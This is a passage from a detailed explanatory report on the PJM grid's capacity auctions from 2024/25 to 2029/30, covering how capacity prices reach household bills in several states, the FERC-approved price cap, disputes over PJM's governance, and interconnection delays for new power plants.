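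The capacity PJM secured grew by about 3,400 megawatts, but new plants and upgrades contributed only 525. Gas capacity increased the most, by 5,639 megawatts. About 2,800 of those came from higher ratings and 2,000 from coal plants that had switched to gas. Those switches mostly moved capacity from one category to another.

Demand growth contributed much more to the first shortfall, in the 2027/28 auction. The forecast peak had risen by about 5,250 megawatts, and PJM attributed nearly 5,100 megawatts of that to data centers. That demand was still in the forecast for 2028/29, so data centers were still contributing to the shortage even though the forecast had risen only slightly since the previous auction.

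### Results from 2024/25 to 2028/29

| Delivery year | Regional price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Target reserve margin | Reserve margin secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 14.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 19.1% | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 20.0% | 14.7% |

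The costs for the first two years are higher than the regional price alone would produce, because some areas paid more. The reserve margin for 2026/27 appears slightly below the target, even though PJM reported securing 139 megawatts more than the requirement, because the margin leaves out some of the capacity that utilities supplied themselves. The table's targets for 2024/25 (14.7%) and 2026/27 (19.1%, according to PJM's *2026/2027 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2025)) are the ones PJM used to calculate the requirements at the time. PJM's latest auction report lists 17.7% and 18.6% for those years.

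The small price changes since 2026/27 come from changes in the price cap, not from supply and demand. PJM calculates the cap by dividing $256.75 per megawatt-day of installed capacity by the accreditation rating of a reference plant. That rating went from 78% to 77% and then to 79%, which produced caps of $329.17, $333.44 and $325. The 2.5% price drop in the latest auction is therefore not evidence that capacity had become easier to find.

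PJM has published two figures for the 2027/28 shortfall. The *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) gives 6,623 megawatts, while the report on the following auction gives 6,516. The difference matches 106.5 megawatts of price-responsive demand, which comes from customers who commit to cut their use automatically when electricity prices rise. PJM can count this commitment as a reduction in the requirement, and only the lower figure includes that reduction. Another PJM document rounds the lower figure to 6,517.

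The shortfall grew by about 315 megawatts between the two auctions using the lower figure, or about 208 using the higher one, so the region was short by a similar amount in both years. PJM created the capacity market in 2007, and these were the first auctions in which the region as a whole missed its requirement.

PJM holds smaller follow-up auctions as each delivery year approaches, so the results are not final. It has scheduled one for 2027/28 in February 2027. By then the forecast may have changed, and some owners may have decided to keep open plants they had planned to retire.

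According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), PJM wrote in May 2026 that the market as currently designed could not secure enough capacity now or in the future, partly because it commits to a price for only one year. A new plant may need decades to repay its cost, but an owner deciding whether to build one learns the price for just a single year.

### The December 2026 auction

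The auction for 2029/30, due to open on 9 December 2026, will use a forecast peak of 171,916 megawatts and a requirement of 158,712 megawatts, according to PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026). The forecast peak is 5,963 megawatts higher than for 2028/29, but the requirement rises by less than half that amount because average accreditation has fallen to 76.68%.

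The requirement per megawatt of demand is lower, but this helps little because the same plants now count for less capacity. PJM's planners modeled 6,133 megawatts more installed capacity than for 2028/29, mostly because of proposed gas and solar projects and plants whose owners had decided not to retire them. After accreditation, the increase was only 1,429 megawatts. Rocha-Garrido calculated that the balance between supply and the requirement was 1,277 megawatts worse than in the 2028/29 model, mainly because of the higher demand forecast. He cautioned that the calculation does not predict the auction result, because some modeled resources may not be available to the auction.

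The cap will be $337.83 because the reference plant's rating has fallen to 76%. The price will probably reach the cap unless sellers offer much more capacity than before or regulators order a large cut in the demand forecast. PJM said in September that a pending FERC decision could still change the demand curve.

PJM's existing rules require a special backstop auction if three auctions in a row secure a reserve margin more than one percentage point below the target. The last two did, and December's could be the third.

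## How an auction price reaches a household bill

PJM charges households for capacity indirectly, through the companies that supply their power. Each June 1, it starts charging these companies a new capacity price, in proportion to how much their customers use when regional demand peaks. When the higher price from the 2024 auction took effect, the companies' average capacity cost rose from $4.16 per megawatt-hour in May 2025 to $18.12 in June, according to Monitoring Analytics. Households saw the increase at different times and in different amounts, depending mainly on how their state buys power.

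### States where households can choose a supplier

In New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Maryland, Ohio and several other parts of PJM's territory, households can choose who supplies their electricity. The local utility delivers the electricity either way, and arranges supply for everyone who has not chosen a supplier, which is called default service.

Utilities usually buy default supply at their own auctions, separate from PJM's. In Washington, D.C., the utility Pepco holds one every year and gives contracts to the lowest bidders, according to the local utility commission's *Electricity Standard Offer Service (SOS) Rates* (DCPSC, 2026). A winning supplier normally has to provide capacity as well as energy, so it includes the expected capacity charge in its bid. Utilities generally pass the resulting price on to customers without profit. New Jersey's regulators say utilities there do so, and AES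 Ohio promises "no mark-up" in its *Energy Supply Options* (2026).

New Jersey buys a third of its default electricity supply each year on three-year contracts, which are meant to spread a jump in prices over three years. In June 2025, the increase reached customers much faster. According to the New Jersey Board of Public Utilities (2025), the average bill at Public Service Electric and Gas (PSE&G) would rise by $26.87 for 650 kilowatt-hours, or 4.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. The newest third of the contracts could not have caused all of this, because they would have had to cost about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour more than the ones they replaced, and their whole price was 10.7 cents. Most of the increase must have come from elsewhere in the supply price, probably from the older contracts. Suppliers had won those before PJM held its delayed capacity auction for 2025/26, and the contracts probably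 let them adjust for the capacity price later.

A household with its own supply contract pays the contract price until the contract ends. In Ohio, customers could avoid much of the 2025 increase with such a contract. Springfield News-Sun's *Electric bills to increase in June* found several one-year offers at 7.89 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the default price at the local utility, Ohio Edison, was rising to 9.35 cents. In Pennsylvania, however, the state's utility commission warned that offers below the default price had become scarcer and often lasted only three to six months.

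### States where utilities own power plants

Most households in Virginia, West Virginia and Kentucky buy electricity from a utility that owns power plants, at rates that cover the cost of building and running them. This can protect customers from the auction price, because the utility sells capacity as well as buying it.

Suppose a utility needs 10,000 megawatts of capacity and owns 9,000. When the price rises from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day, the capacity it buys costs $2.41 million more per day, but its plants earn $2.17 million more. If state regulators credit those earnings to customers, customers pay only the $241,000 difference in extra daily costs. If separate companies own the plants, customers pay the full $2.41 million and the owners keep the extra revenue.

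Utilities can also stay out of the auction by showing PJM that they have enough capacity for their own customers, an option called the Fixed Resource Requirement. For 2026/27, utilities that used this option provided 11,933 megawatts, about 8% of the region's total, according to PJM (2025). Their customers still pay for the plants, and would pay for new ones if demand grew, but the auction does not set the price.

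After New Jersey announced its 2025 increases, PJM spokesman Jeffrey Shields pointed to these differences, telling Utility Dive that "retail regulation and default procurement design and hedging certainly play a role". They explain why the same auction affected some states more than others, but not why the auction price rose. New Jersey's regulators named PJM's auction as the main cause of the state's increases.

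### A worked example

A household's capacity cost depends on how much power it draws in the hours of highest demand, and much less on its total use for the month. A household responsible for 3 kilowatts of capacity, or 0.003 megawatts, would pay:

- 2024/25: 0.003 × $28.92 × 365 ÷ 12 = $2.64 a month
- 2025/26: 0.003 × $269.92 × 365 ÷ 12 = $24.63 a month

The difference is about $22 a month, or $7.33 per kilowatt. That would add 20% to a $110 bill and 15% to a $150 bill. Before the increase, average monthly bills at New Jersey's four regulated utilities ranged from $112 to $163. Higher capacity costs alone could therefore have caused the 20% rise that Reuters reported, but only for households with fairly small bills, high use at peak times and a supplier that passed on the whole increase at once.

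Three kilowatts is also on the high side for an average household. Synapse Energy Economics (2025), a consultancy hired by Washington's consumer advocate, estimated that the average household there would pay $10 more a month. The local capacity price had risen from $49.49 to $269.92, so that estimate implies about 1.5 kilowatts. Monitoring Analytics' average for all customers gives a similar result, an increase of about $13 a month between May and June 2025 for a household using 900 kilowatt-hours. That average includes factories and data centers, which need less capacity per megawatt-hour than homes with air conditioning because they use power more steadily.

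### New Jersey

New Jersey had some of the largest increases in total bills in 2025, but its next supply auction caused almost no further increase. The table uses the state's figures for an average customer using 650 kilowatt-hours a month, before any credits.

| Utility | Before June 2025 | From June 2025 | From June 2026 | Change over both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic City Electric | $162.60 | $190.62 (+17.2%) | $201.76 | +24.1% |
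| Jersey Central Power & Light | $112.25 | $134.92 (+20.2%) | $137.47 | +22.5% |
| PSE&G | $155.84 | $182.71 (+17.2%) | $180.23 | +15.7% |
| Rockland Electric | $140.16 | $165.64 (+18.2%) | $168.93 | +20.5% |

The New Jersey Board of Public Utilities (2026) expected the 2026 supply auction to change bills by between −1.8% and +1.6%, and attributed this partly to the cap on PJM's capacity price. Bills also changed for reasons other than supply. Atlantic City Electric's average bill had already risen almost $11 between June 2025 and the announcement in February 2026, and the new supply contracts then added only 22 cents.

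Stable prices also meant the 2025 increase stayed in place. "The pain is still there, but at least we're not increasing it," Brian Lipman, who represents New Jersey's utility customers, said in WHYY's *New Jersey ratepayers will catch a break on electricity prices*.

### Ohio and Pennsylvania

Regulators and utilities in Ohio and Pennsylvania publish percentage changes in the default supply price. These can look alarming because they apply to only part of the bill. Default prices at Ohio's utilities rose by 10% to 36% in June 2025, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Energy Weekly Briefing* (2025). The Pennsylvania PUC's *#SaveInPA* (2025) put the typical increase at major utilities at 5% to 12%, although it listed increases of 14.6% for Duquesne Light and 16% for PPL.

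The table gives default supply prices in cents per kilowatt-hour. The first two Ohio prices in the "before" column are calculated from the reported percentage increases.

| Utility | Before June 2025 | June 2025 | June 2026 | Change over both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio | 7.33 | 9.97 | 10.12 | +38% |
| AES Ohio | 8.59 | 9.45 | 10.90 | +27% |
| Duquesne Light (Pittsburgh) | 10.85 | 12.43 | 14.14 | +30% |
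| PECO (Philadelphia) | 9.24 | 10.40 | 11.76 | +27% |
| PPL (eastern Pennsylvania) | 10.77 | 12.49 | 13.15 | +22% |

AEP Ohio's 36% increase in 2025 would have added about $24 a month to the bill of a household using 900 kilowatt-hours. But the Scioto Post reported that the utility also expected transmission charges to fall by about $9 a month and other charges by about $5, which would have left a net increase of roughly $10. At Ohio Edison, the average household faced an increase of about $18. That would be a 20% rise only if the household's whole bill had been $90, which would leave about $20 for all other charges after the roughly $70 it already paid for electricity supply.

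AEP Ohio adjusts its default price six times a year, so comparing only June prices can be misleading. Its price was barely higher in June 2026 than a year earlier, but it rose to 10.97 cents in July, according to *Ohio Utilities Price to Compare* on the comparison site ElectricityPlans.

Pennsylvania's utilities adjust their supply prices every June and December. The Pennsylvania PUC's *Consumer Reminder* (2026) estimates that supply makes up roughly half or more of many household bills. At that share, PECO's 6.7% increase in June 2026 would have raised a typical bill by 3% or a little more. PECO's supply price rose again on December 1, 2026, adding nearly $9 to the average monthly bill (Thrasher, *PECO residential electric supply rates rising Dec. 1*, 2026). CBS News' *PECO bills set to increase by over 5%* put the change at about 5.4%. Prices elsewhere in the state also rose that week,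 some by more than 10% (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *Double-digit electricity price increases hit Pennsylvania*, 2026).

PJM's capacity price does not change in December, so the auction cannot directly cause a new increase that month. Utilities may have been replacing cheaper supply contracts with more expensive ones, or recovering costs from earlier months.

### Maryland

Many Maryland customers did not pay the higher capacity price in June 2025 at all. Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Customers to see higher electric bills this fall* (2025) lists when each utility began to collect it and what it would cost an average household each month if spread over a full year:

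- SMECO, a cooperative in southern Maryland: June, about $14
- Pepco: August, about $14
- Delmarva Power: August, about $4
- Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE): September, about $16
- Potomac Edison: October, about $18

Delmarva's customers had a smaller increase because they were already paying more for capacity.

BGE's customers paid nothing extra in summer or winter, when bills are usually highest. Instead, they paid about $30 more a month for three months in autumn and three in spring. That totals $180 a year, close to the $192 they would have paid at $16 a month. In 2024, the Office of People's Counsel had projected an annual increase of about $250 for these households. About $60 of that was to keep two aging power plants near Baltimore open, and the remaining $190 was close to what customers paid. The office's study had expected bills to rise by 2% to 24% across the state, according to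 Utility Dive.

The delay makes BGE's next increase look larger than it was. *Why is my summer BGE bill so high?* (Maryland Office of People's Counsel, 2026) gives a supply price of about 12.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for summer 2026, up from 10.2 cents the summer before. At 900 kilowatt-hours a month, the difference is about $21. But the summer 2025 price left out the new capacity cost, which customers paid only in autumn and spring. Most of the $21 therefore probably came from the auction held two years earlier, in 2024.

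Pepco's supply price rose from 10.4 to 11.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to the office's *Why is my summer Pepco bill so high?*, and Delmarva's rose from 10.5 to 11.0 cents, according to *Why is my summer Delmarva Power bill so high?* (2026). For a Pepco household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month, the higher supply price added $10.80 and a state energy-efficiency surcharge added another $6.15. Pepco's delivery charges have also risen by a third since 2020. Neither the surcharge nor the delivery increase came from PJM's capacity auction, though a customer looking only at the total could easily assume that they did.

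### How well the projections held up

Reuters' projection of increases above 20% was right for at least one utility, Jersey Central Power & Light, whose average bill rose by 20.2% in June 2025. Bills from the other New Jersey utilities rose by nearly as much. State regulators had announced those figures in February, five months before Reuters published its article, so the projection may have been based on them. In Maryland, most customers had no increase from the auction until after June. Some supply prices in Ohio and Pennsylvania rose very sharply, but most households' total bills rose by much less.

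For 2026/27, PJM expected the new capacity price to raise some customers' bills by 1.5% to 5%. It said bills could fall around Baltimore and in Dominion's territory, where local capacity prices had dropped from more than $440 per megawatt-day to $329.17. For the household responsible for 3 kilowatts, the increase in the regional price from $269.92 to $329.17 would add $5.41 a month, or 3.6% of a $150 bill.

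State estimates were broadly similar. In *Data center power demands drive record power auction prices*, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel predicted monthly increases of $3.21 for Potomac Edison's customers and $5.24 for Delmarva's. It expected BGE's customers to save $3.36 after a credit for the two plants near Baltimore. Customers had been paying to keep those plants open past their planned retirement, and under new rules PJM sells the plants' capacity and returns the revenue. In Illinois, the utility ComEd expected the auction to add $2 to $3 to the average monthly bill.

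Most bill changes in June 2026 were within or below PJM's range, but the average bill in Washington rose by 6.2%, or $8.79, which was above it. PJM had estimated only the effect of the capacity price, and the DCPSC also listed plant retirements and renewable energy requirements among the reasons for Washington's increase. Changes in total bills therefore can't confirm or refute PJM's estimate. For most customers, the second increase was much smaller than the first, as one would expect when the regional capacity price rose by 22% after rising ninefold.

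### Why wholesale costs rose 76% and bills did not

Wholesale power in PJM cost an average of $136.53 per megawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2026, up 76% from $77.78 a year earlier. *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (Bloomberg, via Energy Connects, 2026) uses "power bill" in its headline to describe this increase in wholesale cost, but household bills rose by far less.

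Monitoring Analytics divided the cost as follows, in dollars per megawatt-hour:

| Part of wholesale cost | Jan–Mar 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Increase | Share of total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $54.67 | $97.56 | $42.89 | 73% |
| Capacity | $3.57 | $17.78 | $14.21 | 24% |
| Transmission | $17.86 | $18.80 | $0.94 | 2% |
| Other grid services and administration | $1.68 | $2.39 | $0.71 | 1% |
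| Total | $77.78 | $136.53 | $58.75 | 100% |

Nearly three-quarters of the increase came from energy, much of it because of January's winter storm. In March, wholesale power was still 29% more expensive than a year earlier, but energy cost almost the same as in March 2025, and capacity accounted for nearly 90% of the increase. By June, the higher capacity price had been in effect for a year, so wholesale power, at $89.19, cost only 2% more than in June 2025.

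The increase of almost 400% also looks more dramatic because capacity costs started from an unusually low level. Figures in David Gardiner and Associates' *PJM Wholesale Cost Updates Based on IMM Data* (2026) show that capacity averaged $3.65 per megawatt-hour in 2024, the lowest annual average since the capacity market began in 2007. The $17.78 in early 2026 was higher than any annual average since 2007, but only 25% above the 2010 average of $14.18.

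Most households pay fixed supply prices, so a storm in January does not change what they pay per kilowatt-hour in February. They had also been paying the higher capacity price since sometime in 2025, so it was not a new increase in early 2026. Supply is only part of the bill, which also pays for local wires. Even if supply made up half the bill and rose by the full 76%, the total would rise by only 38%.

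Large commercial customers on New Jersey's default service had less protection. They pay the current market price for energy, so the January spike raised their costs immediately. Private contracts cover about 81% of the demand from large commercial customers in the state, and the spike's effect on those customers depended on their contract terms.

Fixed prices shield households from the cost only temporarily. A supplier that lost money during the storm can bid a higher price in the next default-service auction, and if its competitors also lost money, customers will later pay part of the cost.

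### Bill credits and other state relief

States can't change PJM's capacity price themselves, but they can decide when customers pay it and whether other money offsets some of the cost.

In May 2025, the Maryland Public Service Commission considered spreading BGE's capacity costs over four, six or 24 months and chose six. The commission's *Maryland PSC Issues Orders to Mitigate Rate Increases* (2025) describes the aim as avoiding "rate shock" in the months of highest use. Customers still paid the whole cost. The commission also approved a refund of about $800,000 for Delmarva customers who had been overcharged for delivery, but it was worth only 30 cents a month to the average household.

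On January 20, 2026, the day she took office, New Jersey Governor Mikie Sherrill declared a state of emergency over utility costs and ordered regulators to use bill credits to offset the supply increases due in June. They had to issue at least a first set of credits to all residential customers by July 1. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ electric bills won't rise this summer* described the situation as "credits coming, rates stable, costs still painfully high". The supply auction had raised bills at only two of the four utilities, by $2.23 a month at most, so a small credit could offset the 2026 increase. Offsetting the 2025 increase as well would have taken more than $20 a month for each household.

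A credit lowers what the customer pays but not what the supplier charges, so the state has to find the money elsewhere. Maryland's 2026 Utility RELIEF Act puts $100 million into the state's energy-efficiency programs and scales them back, which lowers the surcharge on bills. The Office of People's Counsel welcomed the immediate savings but warned that cutting programs that help households use less electricity would probably raise costs in the long run.

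## The price cap and the political fight over PJM

The price cap began with a complaint that Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, filed with FERC in December 2024, five months after the capacity price rose ninefold at auction. He asked FERC to lower the maximum price in later auctions. Shapiro and PJM settled in January 2025, and PJM asked FERC to approve the agreement in February. According to Troutman Energy Report, the agreement cut the maximum from about $500 per megawatt-day to about $325 and set a floor of about $175 for the 2026/27 and 2027/28 delivery years. FERC accepted it in April, finding that a narrower price range would make the auctions less volatile.

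The cap was still 20% above the price that had prompted the complaint, so it limited further increases without reversing the first one. The floor protects sellers by keeping the price from falling below about $175, six times the 2024/25 price, even if the region had a large surplus again. So far the floor has made no difference, because every auction since has reached the cap.

The settlement did not end Shapiro's dispute with PJM. By July 2025 he was threatening to take Pennsylvania out of PJM, and *FERC warns PJM's power market players against inaction* (Tamborrino, Camacho and Aton, 2026) reported that the threat still stood a year later. In January 2026 all 13 governors joined the White House in asking PJM to extend the cap, according to E&E News' *FERC commissioners praise efforts to address PJM reliability crisis*. PJM filed the extension in February, and FERC approved it on April 28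 for 2028/29 and 2029/30.

In the same month that PJM asked FERC to extend the price cap and floor, PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) listed both among five causes of the region's first capacity shortfall. PJM told FERC that it needed more time to redesign its markets and that the capped price was still high enough to keep existing plants open. One FERC commissioner who voted for the extension wrote in a concurrence that the cap would make matters worse unless PJM changed its market rules and the states changed how they permit and procure power plants.

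### What prices would have been without the cap

PJM has simulated each of the three capped auctions without the cap and floor, using the offers that sellers actually made.

| Delivery year | Price with the cap | Simulated price without it | Extra cost without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | about $2.9 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | about $9.6 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $13.3 billion |

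PJM calculated the $13.3 billion figure. The other two costs are rough estimates, found by multiplying the difference in price by the capacity PJM bought. The three costs total about $26 billion over three years, though some customers would not have paid their full share.

Without the cap, the 2028/29 price would add about $10 a month to the bill of a household responsible for 1.5 kilowatts of capacity, if its supplier passed on the full amount. In the Chicago area, where the simulated price was higher, at $776.69 per megawatt-day, the same household's bill would rise by about $21 a month.

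PJM cautions that it doesn't know how sellers would have behaved without the cap. For 2028/29, different asking prices would probably have mattered little, because PJM bought every megawatt of year-round capacity in the simulation and was still short. Its demand curve, not any owner's offer, set the $554.72 price. A different amount of capacity could have changed the result. If the cap led owners to sell capacity elsewhere or developers to abandon projects, the simulation leaves that capacity out.

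### The case for the cap

Supporters of the cap argue that high prices cannot produce new plants in time. Recent auctions were held about two years or less before the delivery year, while PJM reports that gas turbines and large transformers now take three to four years to arrive. It estimates that developing a new gas plant takes 44 months, up from 24. A developer who started work the day after the July 2026 auction would finish around March 2030, nearly two years after the 2028/29 delivery year begins. Until then, the extra money from a higher price would mostly go to existing plants.

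The 2028/29 results strongly support this argument. Removing the cap would have brought in 77 more megawatts, all from gas plants, when the region was 6,831 megawatts short. Customers would have paid $13.3 billion to close about 1% of the gap. PJM's report gives $2.5 billion as the capital cost of a large new plant, so the same money could have paid for five. But the auction can't direct the money to new plants, because every seller receives the same price.

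The cap did make the 2027/28 shortage worse, but the region would have missed its target by a wide margin without it. Sellers asked more than the cap for 810 megawatts, about 12% of that year's shortfall. Coal plants accounted for about 600 of those megawatts and gas plants for most of the rest.

An owner who can't sell a plant's capacity may also close the plant, which would make a one-year loss of capacity permanent. Coal offers fell by 3,541 megawatts in the next auction, mainly because of planned retirements and conversions to gas. PJM doesn't say whether the cap contributed to any of those decisions.

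### The case against it

Critics of the cap mostly worry about its long-term effects. Investors are supposed to be able to judge from the price how scarce capacity is, and with the cap they no longer can. The capped price was about the same in 2026/27, when the region narrowly met its requirement, as in the two years when the region fell far short. Between the last two auctions, the price fell by 2.5% even though the shortage grew slightly. The simulated prices rose each year as conditions worsened.

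The cap also hides local shortages. Without it, developers and large customers would have seen that capacity around Chicago was worth $222 more per megawatt-day than elsewhere in the region.

PJM adds that plant owners may sell to neighboring grids that pay more. Its figures partly support this. Capacity that owners exported or withdrew from PJM's market fell from 1,525 to 1,426 megawatts in the first capped auction, then rose to 2,441 in the second and stayed near that level in the third. But PJM changed how it recorded exports in the year of the increase, so the new method may account for part of it. Even if the cap caused the whole increase, about 1,000 megawatts would be a small part of the shortfall.

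The cap's effect on new plants is harder to measure. A developer who started in December 2026 would finish around August 2030, after the cap is due to expire, so the cap can discourage them only if they expect PJM to extend it again or intervene in some other way. That fear is reasonable, because PJM introduced the cap for two auctions and has already extended it to four. PJM also concedes that frequent rule changes make developers reluctant to commit billions of dollars.

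Deputy Energy Secretary James Danly made a similar criticism at a FERC conference in July 2026, saying PJM had "not wanted to show confidence" in its own pricing model. FERC shares responsibility for that record. The commissioner who wrote the concurrence described PJM as being in "a constant state of triage" since FERC ordered it to pause its auctions in a case that began with a 2016 complaint.

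In the auctions so far, the cap saved customers a lot of money and kept out little capacity that could have been ready in time. The results can't show how many plants developers would have started if they had expected higher prices after 2030.

### Who controls PJM

The dispute over prices soon extended to who runs PJM. PJM's members elect its board and can vote board members out, and in 2025 they removed two, including the chair, Mark Takahashi. At the July 2026 conference, FERC commissioner David LaCerte said that "the players should not be able to fire the referees" over unpopular decisions. The chief executive, Manu Asthana, had announced before the removals that he would leave, and David Mills succeeded him.

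Governors object that states have no vote in PJM and can only advise it, mainly through the Organization of PJM States, which represents their utility commissions. States have less formal authority in PJM than in any other multistate grid operator, according to *Corporate PJM members shoot down consumer advocate proposal to reform grid operator* (Power Play NJ, 2026). The newsletter, which campaigns for consumers, reports that all 13 governors want a system closer to New England's, where a committee of states has a formal role.

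Much of the dispute is about two sections of the Federal Power Act, which Altenburg (2026), in *A "Grave Legitimacy Crisis" at PJM*, explains:

- Under Section 205, PJM proposes a rule and must show that it is "just and reasonable". FERC generally has to accept a proposal that meets this test, even if the commissioners would prefer another.
- Under Section 206, anyone can challenge an existing rule, but must first prove that it is unjust or unreasonable. FERC then chooses the replacement.

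Only PJM could propose a new price cap under Section 205, so Shapiro had to use Section 206, the harder route. Once he and PJM had settled, PJM could propose the cap under Section 205.

PJM's board can file capacity market changes on its own under Section 205, but it needs the members' approval to change the rules for the energy market or transmission planning. Approval takes a two-thirds vote, so any two of the five member sectors can block a proposal. The 15 state consumer advocates share a sector with 22 other voting members, including large industrial companies, and can't block anything without support from another sector.

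### FERC's September deadline

At PJM's annual meeting in May 2026, FERC chair Laura Swett called PJM's governance "unacceptable" and said PJM faced "a serious legitimacy crisis", Utility Dive reported. LaCerte was blunter, saying, "There's definitely sticks in the closet we could take out" (Siegel, 2026, *Federal energy regulator signals crackdown on biggest US grid operator*).

At the July conference, Swett gave PJM's members and the states until the end of September to agree on reforms and said FERC would otherwise impose its own. *FERC will impose reforms if PJM fails to adopt changes by September* (Howland, 2026) reports that participants broadly supported a more independent board and more influence for states. Peter Lake, a White House energy official, praised the grid operators in Texas and the Midwest for giving companies a "voice but not a veto".

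In August, PJM (2026) proposed eight reforms, and FERC mediators began confidential talks on September 1. On September 30, PJM's members voted on a revised plan from PJM's management, a plan from consumer advocates, and a plan from a group of member companies. They approved only the companies' plan.

| Issue | Current rule | What PJM's management proposed | Plan the members approved |
|---|---|---|---|
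| Board terms | Three years | Nine years in August, four in September | Four years |
| Members' votes | Binding | Advisory (August) | Binding, including in lower committees |
| State proposals to FERC on capacity supply | No right to file under Section 205 | Allowed with backing from most states, including at least eight with 66% of demand (September) | Same backing, plus two-thirds of the members |
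| State seats on the committee that nominates the board | None | Two, plus an independent member (September) | One |

The consumer advocates' plan would have given members no veto over state proposals. Power Play NJ blames the companies for weakening the reforms, but PJM's management had retreated too, cutting its proposed board terms from nine years to four during the talks. Management's August plan had also made state filings subject to a member vote, a condition it later dropped.

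PJM told FERC that state representatives were not satisfied with the approved plan. In a letter to PJM's board, the Organization of PJM States and the governors' group argued that the plan would expand the companies' power, partly by giving members new rights to file capacity proposals. Danielle Friel Otten, a Pennsylvania legislator, said the members had responded by "voting themselves veto power over the very decisions at issue".

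FERC did not immediately carry out Swett's threat. On November 2, Consumers for Better Grid's *Federal Energy Regulators Must Stand by Promises to Reform PJM* (2026) still urged FERC to reject the members' plan and require a formal role for states. As of November 11, the timeline on FERC's *pjm reforms* page listed no action after the August notice that set up the talks. No ruling on governance had been reported by early December.

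### What FERC can impose

FERC may have less power than Swett's deadline implied. In 2004, a federal appeals court ruled that FERC could not order California's grid operator to replace its board. R Street's *Testimony on FERC Technical Conference Regarding PJM Governance and Stakeholder Reforms* argued that legal precedent limits FERC's ability to dictate many specific reforms, and that PJM, its members and the states could fix the problems themselves.

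Lawyers disagree most sharply about filing rights. Joseph Kelliher, a former FERC chairman, argues in *States cannot be granted filing rights under Section 205* (2026) that the law doesn't allow states to hold these rights. He urged FERC to reject a proposal for states to share them with PJM and its transmission owners. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School argues in *FERC has options for modernizing PJM's governance* (2026) that FERC's authority over transmission lets it change who holds filing rights and adjust the committee that nominates PJM's board.

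States also have power outside PJM. If FERC approves a plan they oppose, they can hold up permits for the power plants or transmission lines the plan depends on. R Street warned that such retaliation would hurt everyone involved, which is a practical reason to give states a say earlier.

Whether governance reform would lower bills is less certain. Kent Chandler, a former Kentucky regulator now at R Street, agreed that PJM's governance was "broken" but told Utility Dive that fixing it would not help with many of the region's current problems. The price cap supports his point, because PJM's board didn't need the members' approval and could file it within weeks of the settlement. Reform would make more difference to energy market rules and transmission planning, where members can currently stop the board from using Section 205.

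### What leaving PJM would involve

A state's utilities, rather than the state itself, are members of PJM and let it operate their transmission lines. A governor who wanted the state out of PJM would therefore need the utilities to leave voluntarily, or the state's legislature or utility commission to make them. FERC would still regulate interstate transmission, so it would have to approve new rules for the lines.

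Someone would also have to take over PJM's work. The utilities could join a neighboring grid operator, such as the one in the Midwest, or the state could create its own. New York has a single-state operator, but FERC regulates it too. A new operator would need control rooms, software and markets, and it would have to coordinate constantly with PJM because power would still flow across the state line.

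PJM has already bought capacity for delivery years through May 2029, and customers in a state that left could still owe their share. Duquesne Light, the Pittsburgh utility, ran into this problem when it tried to move to the Midwest's grid operator in 2007. FERC conditionally approved the move but held that the utility's customers remained responsible for capacity PJM had already bought. Duquesne decided in 2008 to stay in PJM.

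Pennsylvania produces much more electricity than it uses, but leaving PJM would not guarantee that the surplus stays in the state. Private companies own most of its power plants and could keep selling to PJM if prices there were higher. To keep more of that capacity for its own customers, the state would have to outbid PJM or sign long-term contracts. It would also lose some of the benefit of sharing reserves with a larger region.

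A utility could leave PJM even if its state did not. American Electric Power, which owns utilities in Ohio and several other PJM states, is reviewing its membership. Its chief executive, William Fehrman, said that without action "we could still be having these same conversations in 10 years", according to E&E News' *In pivotal move, PJM puts new power market designs on the table*. If the company left, Ohio would be split between two grid operators unless the state's other utilities followed.

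In May 2026, PJM official Craig Glazer and former vice president Vincent Duane warned that members leaving PJM would create more uncertainty for customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *PJM Official Warns of Uncertainty If Members Exit Grid Operator* (2026). PJM has an interest in keeping its members, but its critics have yet to explain how a departing state would get cheaper capacity.

### Breaking PJM up

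Some federal officials have suggested dividing PJM, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center-Driven Power Price Spike Threatens Top Grid Operator* (2026). Swett raised the possibility in her May speech, saying that if PJM could not serve such a large and varied region, "perhaps it simply has grown too big to function." She pointed out that some PJM states rely on markets for power while others let utilities own the plants. Smaller groups of similar states might agree on rules more easily.

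FERC's official timeline lists no proposal to break up PJM. A breakup would not end the shortage, because the region would still have the same power plants and data centers. Capacity prices might be lower in areas with plenty of generation, while areas that depend on imports, such as Northern Virginia, would probably pay more.

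## Why new power plants have been slow to arrive

New plants and upgrades supplied only 525 megawatts in the July 2026 auction, which left the region 6,831 megawatts short. PJM mostly blames obstacles developers face after it approves their projects. Its critics put more blame on PJM's slow approvals and late auctions.

### How a plant gets connected

A new plant changes how power flows across the grid and can overload lines far from its site, so PJM studies each proposal before letting the plant connect. Until 2023 it studied proposals in the order they arrived, which caused problems whenever a developer dropped out. Suppose three plants plan to use the same line and the first must pay to upgrade it. If that plant's developer withdraws, the second plant may need the upgrade instead, and PJM has to redo the studies for both remaining plants.

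In July 2023 PJM began moving to a system it calls "first-ready, first-served", which studies projects in groups called cycles. Nestel (2026), in *Cycle 01 Application Reminders*, and FERC (2026) describe the main steps:

1. The developer applies before a deadline, with a deposit to pay for the studies, a second "readiness" deposit, proof of the right to use the site, and technical data.
2. PJM checks the application and publishes models of the grid, which help developers decide whether to go ahead.
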